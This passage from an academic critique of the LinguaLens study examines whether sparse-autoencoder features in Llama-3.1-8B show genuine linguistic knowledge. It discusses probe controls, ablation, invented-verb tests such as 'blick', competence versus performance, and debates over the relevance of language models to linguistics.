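Jing and colleagues report no comparison with a second set of SAEs, an untrained model, a probe, or a difference of means. They looked for one consequence of feature splitting when they edited up to four features together, but they did not look for absorption.

| Test | Results most at risk | Results least at risk |
|---|---|---|
| New seed or more data | Chinese–English overlap and the four stages of layers, which both depend on which individual features the search accepted | Features for phrases and common grammatical categories |
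| Untrained model | Vowels and stress; causality and other relations between clauses, if one word marks them | Past tense, if the verbs vary; interventions |
| Word counts, probe or difference of means | Simile and discourse markers; the claim that SAE features are the best unit of analysis | Metaphor, which has no usual cue word |
| Splitting and absorption | Low scores, such as those for metaphor and Chinese morphology, and weak ablation effects | High scores |

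The Chinese–English overlap is the result most sensitive to the choice of seed. A phenomenon with three accepted features in English can only have an overlap of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so losing one feature can change it by about 33 percentage points. Averaging over 24 phenomena and many layers reduces this noise, but a new seed that replaces most of the features could also change how often the two languages share one. Repeating the calculation with SAEs trained with a different seed would show whether semantics and pragmatics still have the highest overlap.

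## What a claim of linguistic knowledge requires

People could disagree about whether Llama-3.1-8B knows the English past tense even if a past-tense feature reappeared in a retrained SAE, outperformed a word-count baseline and was missing from an untrained model. Part of the disagreement would be about "knows", which can mean at least four things here.

| What "the model knows the past tense" can mean | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
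|---|---|---|
| Readable: the activations contain information about tense | A probe separates past from present on verbs it was not trained on | Whether the model uses the information |
| Selective: some component responds to the past tense | An SAE feature is active on "walked" and "went" and inactive on "walks" and "wicked" | Whether the component affects the output |
| Used: the model relies on that component | Removing it in the middle of a past-tense story makes the model slip into the present | Whether it works for verbs the model has never met |
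| General: the model follows a rule and not a list of cases | Given the invented verb "blick", the model writes "Yesterday they blicked" | Which components are responsible |

A model can form the past tense correctly, have a component for the past tense, and use that component, and these are three fairly independent claims. A model could write "blicked" as the past tense of the made-up verb "blick" without having any single component for the past tense, and it could have such a component and never use it.

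Probes are the usual evidence that a property can be read from a model's activations, provided they do much worse on random labels, the control that Bondielli and colleagues used. Even a sound probe may find information that hardly matters to the model. Elazar and colleagues, cited by Millière, removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that a property could be easy to read but have little effect on the model's predictions.

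To show that a component is selective, researchers need controls that closely resemble the phenomenon. In the LinguaLens check against other constructions, the past-tense feature was inactive on every sentence for the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness", so it doesn't respond to word endings in general. The check also needs sentences that contain "-ed" without a past event, such as "a wicked smile" or "The fence will be painted", which it did not include.

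To show that a model uses a component, researchers have to remove the component at a point where the model would normally need it. Forcing it to a high value shows only that it can produce the effect.

### Readable syntax and good grammar

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with more readable syntax also make fewer grammatical mistakes, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. They trained three kinds of probe on about 40,000 sentences in which a parser had marked which word depends on which. In "The dog barks", for example, "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "barks". Two of the probes estimate how far apart two words are in this tree of links, and the third predicts which word each word depends on. They ran the probes on the acceptable sentences in BLiMP, calculated the share of links each probe recovered, and compared it with the share of BLiMP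 pairs the model got right.

Across the 32 models, those that scored ten points higher on either distance probe scored on average about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, a difference too small to distinguish from zero with so few models (p = 0.12 and 0.16). Scores on the other probe were unrelated to BLiMP scores. When Agarwal and colleagues analysed the 13 groups of phenomena separately, they found a significant relation only for words like "themselves", and only with the two distance probes. They are cautious about this result because their control probe for word similarity also predicted scores on one of the groups.

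Most links in a sentence have nothing to do with the mistake in question, so an overall probe score could hide a relation between the probe's success and the model's. The researchers therefore took four of the hardest sentence types and checked only the link that mattered, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of the four types, for most models, either the probe or the model succeeded while the other failed on 40% to 60% of the sentences, about as often as two unrelated coin tosses would disagree. Only 8 of the 67 sentence types had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong.

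Agarwal and colleagues conclude that how well a probe reads syntax from a model doesn't predict the model's grammatical performance at all. Their data don't support such a strong conclusion for the comparison between models. The highest of the three overall correlations works out at about 0.28, and with 32 models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The comparisons of single sentences are better evidence because each type has 1,000 pairs.

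A probe's success at recovering syntax is therefore a poor reason to expect good grammar from the model. But the study doesn't show that models ignore syntax, because Agarwal and colleagues changed no activations, and a model might rely on structural information in a form other than the parser's tree.

Like a probe score, FRC measures how well a phenomenon can be read from a feature. LinguaLens could be used for a similar check within one model, by testing whether Llama-3.1-8B handles phenomena with a high FRC better than those with a low FRC. With 99 English phenomena, even a correlation of 0.2 would be distinguishable from zero.

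### When an internal state represents something

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use it. Philosophers of cognitive science try to specify what a state needs, beyond carrying information, to represent something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the state can misrepresent the property. To illustrate the third criterion, suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model misidentified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state inside BERT normally marks verbs but marked a noun in this case.

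English verbs like "put" are a good test of a past-tense feature because they look the same in the present and past. After "They put the cups away and", the model could continue with "went" or "go". If raising the feature on "put" favored "went" and setting the feature to zero favored "go", the later layers would be using its value as information about time. In "Every morning they put the cups away and", where "put" is more naturally read as present tense, the raised value would be an error that led the model to favor "went".

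In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) sets stricter requirements on use and none on error. The system must be able to use the information, this use must enable behavior that withstands small changes in circumstances, and the state must help cause that behavior. Yetman leaves out error because a representation can be mostly wrong and still work. For example, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is good enough for someone who drives only on highways.

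Treating SAE features as capable of error is useful because researchers then have to specify what each feature is supposed to track. For example, the simile feature in SAELing is weakly active on "like" in "He looks like his father". This activation is a slight error if the feature represents simile, but correct if it represents the word "like".

### A rule or a list

Llama-3.1-8B was probably trained on text containing the past tense of nearly every English verb, so it could get them all right from a memorized list. Success in new situations is the best sign that such a list can't explain a model's performance. Yetman's example is a small network that learned the board game Othello from transcripts. Researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of its training data, and 99.98% of its moves were still legal in a test that included those games.

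In grammar, the new situations are invented words. Jean Berko introduced this method in 1958 by asking children for the plural of words like "wug". Language models have had mixed results on such tests:

- *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) used the verb "blorked". People extended it from active to passive sentences. No model did so categorically unless the context made it easy to compare the verb to a familiar one such as "drink", and then only some did.
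- *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared networks trained on Spanish verb forms with 107 Spanish speakers, using 15 invented verbs. As the title states, the networks learned the pattern but didn't extend it as people do.
- *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) asked for the plurals of 30 invented nouns per language in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Accuracy depended more on the size of the language community than on the complexity of the grammar, presumably because larger communities produce more text.

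The nouns in the last test were real nouns with the first consonant changed, so a model could also succeed by copying the plural of a rhyming word. "Blick" has the same weakness, since it rhymes with "kick". A stricter test would include verbs that resemble no English verb, such as "smairg".

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing all four claims for one phenomenon, the choice between "a" and "an". In three small models, Kim and Lee trained a classifier on the embeddings of words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It got 129 of 132 right.

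They then generated 500 artificial token embeddings that resemble those of real words, removed the part along the classifier's direction, and added back a chosen amount of it. Each token stood for the noun in a Chinese sentence that the models had to translate. Moving the token along this direction switched the models' preference from "a" to "an". The tokens were not in the training data, so the models can't have memorised an article for them.

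A model chooses the article before it writes the noun, so it must anticipate the noun. Kim and Lee mapped the direction back to the point where the model chooses the article and changed the activation along it, which reversed 84% to 90% of the choices at the best layers.

This is good evidence that the models treat all the words in a class alike, but weaker evidence about how a word gets into its class. Kim and Lee labelled words by how they behave with "a" and "an" in Wikipedia, and these models use the same list of numbers to represent a word they read and to score it as the next word. After "an", the models have to raise the scores of all the words that can follow it. A shared direction for "follows 'an'" could therefore develop without any information about sound, and it would include "hour" because the models have read "an hour". Kim and Lee also set the class of their invented noun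 themselves, whereas a child who hears "wug" has to work out its class from the word. When they asked the models whether the invented noun begins with a vowel sound, moving it along the direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers, which is consistent with a direction learned without information about sound.

A full test of whether a model knows the past tense would need both a feature that makes the model treat any verb as past and an invented verb that the model puts into the past without help. Jing and colleagues report no test with invented verbs.

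### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky distinguished in 1965 between competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of grammar, and performance, what the speaker does with it despite limited memory and distractions. A tired speaker who says "The keys to the cabinet is" still knows the agreement rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to models, arguing that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has a capacity.

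Millière's chapter discusses a study in which Lakretz and colleagues found that transformers did worse than chance on the inner verb in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", and concluded that the models can't handle this kind of nesting. The people they tested had received instructions, examples and feedback, but the models had received none. When Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a large language model, a few example sentences first, it did better than the people.

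The form of the question also matters. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that models trained only to predict text assign probabilities that reflect grammaticality, but seem unable to judge it when asked directly. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, suggest that a model may use different systems to write and to answer questions about language. Hanna and Mueller's results on Gemma also suggest this. The probability of "blicked" after "Yesterday they" is therefore a better test than the question "What is the past tense of 'blick'?"

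Anyone can attribute a model's failure to performance rather than competence, so a claim of hidden competence needs evidence of its own. Millière suggests that models may have competing mechanisms, and that the wrong one sometimes determines the output. Researchers could test this by switching off the wrong mechanism and checking whether the errors disappear.

### Whether models matter to linguistics

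A model could know the past tense in all four senses and still not help us understand people. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the term "insulationists" for people who, like Chomsky, consider model performance irrelevant to linguistic theory. The opposite extreme is the view that a model is a better theory than the existing ones if it predicts people's linguistic behavior better.

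Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call models "useless for linguistics". They argue, among other things, that models analyse strings of words, while people build hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn from sound but learn more than patterns of sound. Grammars can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical. What a model has learned is therefore an empirical question. Futrell and Mahowald cite probing and intervention studies that found hierarchical structure. They accept that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do, and they don't want models to replace linguistic theory.

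The argument from impossible languages is harder to answer. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that children can't acquire rules based on the linear order of words, whereas models can. A language that put its past-tense marker on the third word of every sentence would be impossible in this sense. If a model could learn it as easily as English, its success with English wouldn't help explain why human languages are the way they are. Futrell and Mahowald had cited a study of their own in which models learned English better than impossible variants. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the variant the models found hardest was randomly shuffled text, which isn't a language, and cite other studies in which models learned reversed text as well as normal text.

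Millière also discusses Dupre's argument that if people's competence differs greatly from their performance, a model trained on what people write may never acquire human competence, however well it writes. Millière replies that many linguists don't accept that the gap is so large. One reason to believe in a large gap was that language seemed impossible to learn from examples alone, and the success of language models weakens that reason.

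*A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (2025) compares a trained model to an adult's grammar and the network's architecture to a child's innate capacity. On this comparison, the dispute over impossible languages is about what an untrained network could learn, while the claim in LinguaLens is about what one trained model has learned. An ability to learn impossible languages would not undermine that claim, just as it would not stop a person from knowing English.

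### From FRC and FIC to "genuine linguistic knowledge"

Jing and colleagues don't set out their argument step by step, but it seems to have five premises and a conclusion.

| Step | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| 1. For many phenomena, some SAE feature has a high FRC. | Yes, though the published scores are probably somewhat too high. |
| 2. A feature with a high FRC encodes the phenomenon. | For some phenomena. For others, such as causality, it may encode only a cue word. |
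| 3. Changing the feature changes the phenomenon in the output, as FIC measures. | For some features, mainly when researchers strengthen them. The evidence for the past tense is too weak to tell. |
| 4. If a feature encodes a phenomenon and can change it in the output, the model uses the feature to handle the phenomenon. | No. |
| 5. A model that uses such features knows the phenomena. | It depends on what "knows" means. |
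| Conclusion: language models have genuine linguistic knowledge. | These steps don't establish it. |

The most serious problem is inferring that a model uses a feature because changing the feature changes the output. Enhancing feature 4:mlp:961 in Pythia-70M could produce plural verbs even where the model doesn't use the feature for agreement, and the enhancement experiments in LinguaLens can't rule out such cases. Ablation could, but the ablation results are the weakest part of LinguaLens.

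If "knows" means only that the model uses an internal encoding, the fifth premise is true by definition. But "genuine" suggests a contrast with repeating memorised patterns. In that case, the argument also needs evidence that the model can handle new cases. A defender could cite the new past-tense sentences that Llama-3.1-8B regularly writes. These are relevant evidence, but they come from the model's output, which was available before anyone trained an SAE.

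The conclusion is also much broader than the evidence, which comes from one model. Jing and colleagues have good evidence that the past tense is readable and that one feature is fairly selective for it. They have almost no evidence that the model uses this feature, since ablating it had hardly more effect than ablating random ones.

### When the search finds nothing

Even if the search had found no past-tense feature in any layer, the model might still know the past tense. The SAE might have lost the information or split it among dozens of features for particular verbs. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. An adult can surely follow any clues the child can, and might follow some that the child can't.

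The model might also divide grammar into different categories from the textbooks that Jing and colleagues used as the source of their 145 phenomena. A model with one feature for completed events, active on both "walked" and "has walked", might have no feature specifically for the past tense and still use that tense correctly. Futrell and Mahowald likewise refuse to conclude that models lack linguistic structure just because their representations don't match a particular theory.

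A language model may know some things without having a detector for them, which is one possible reason Hardy and Padó found no reliable features for grammatical violations.

Yetman grants that if every probe fails, this is strong though not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. This is reasonable if the methods differ, for example a probe, a trained direction and an SAE. Running the same SAE search on 32 layers is much weaker evidence, because every search can miss the information for the same reasons. Researchers could instead test the model's behavior on dozens of invented verbs, with a few worked examples in the prompt. If it still assigned "Yesterday they blick" as much probability as "Yesterday they blicked", that would be a much better reason than a missing feature to doubt that it knows the rule.
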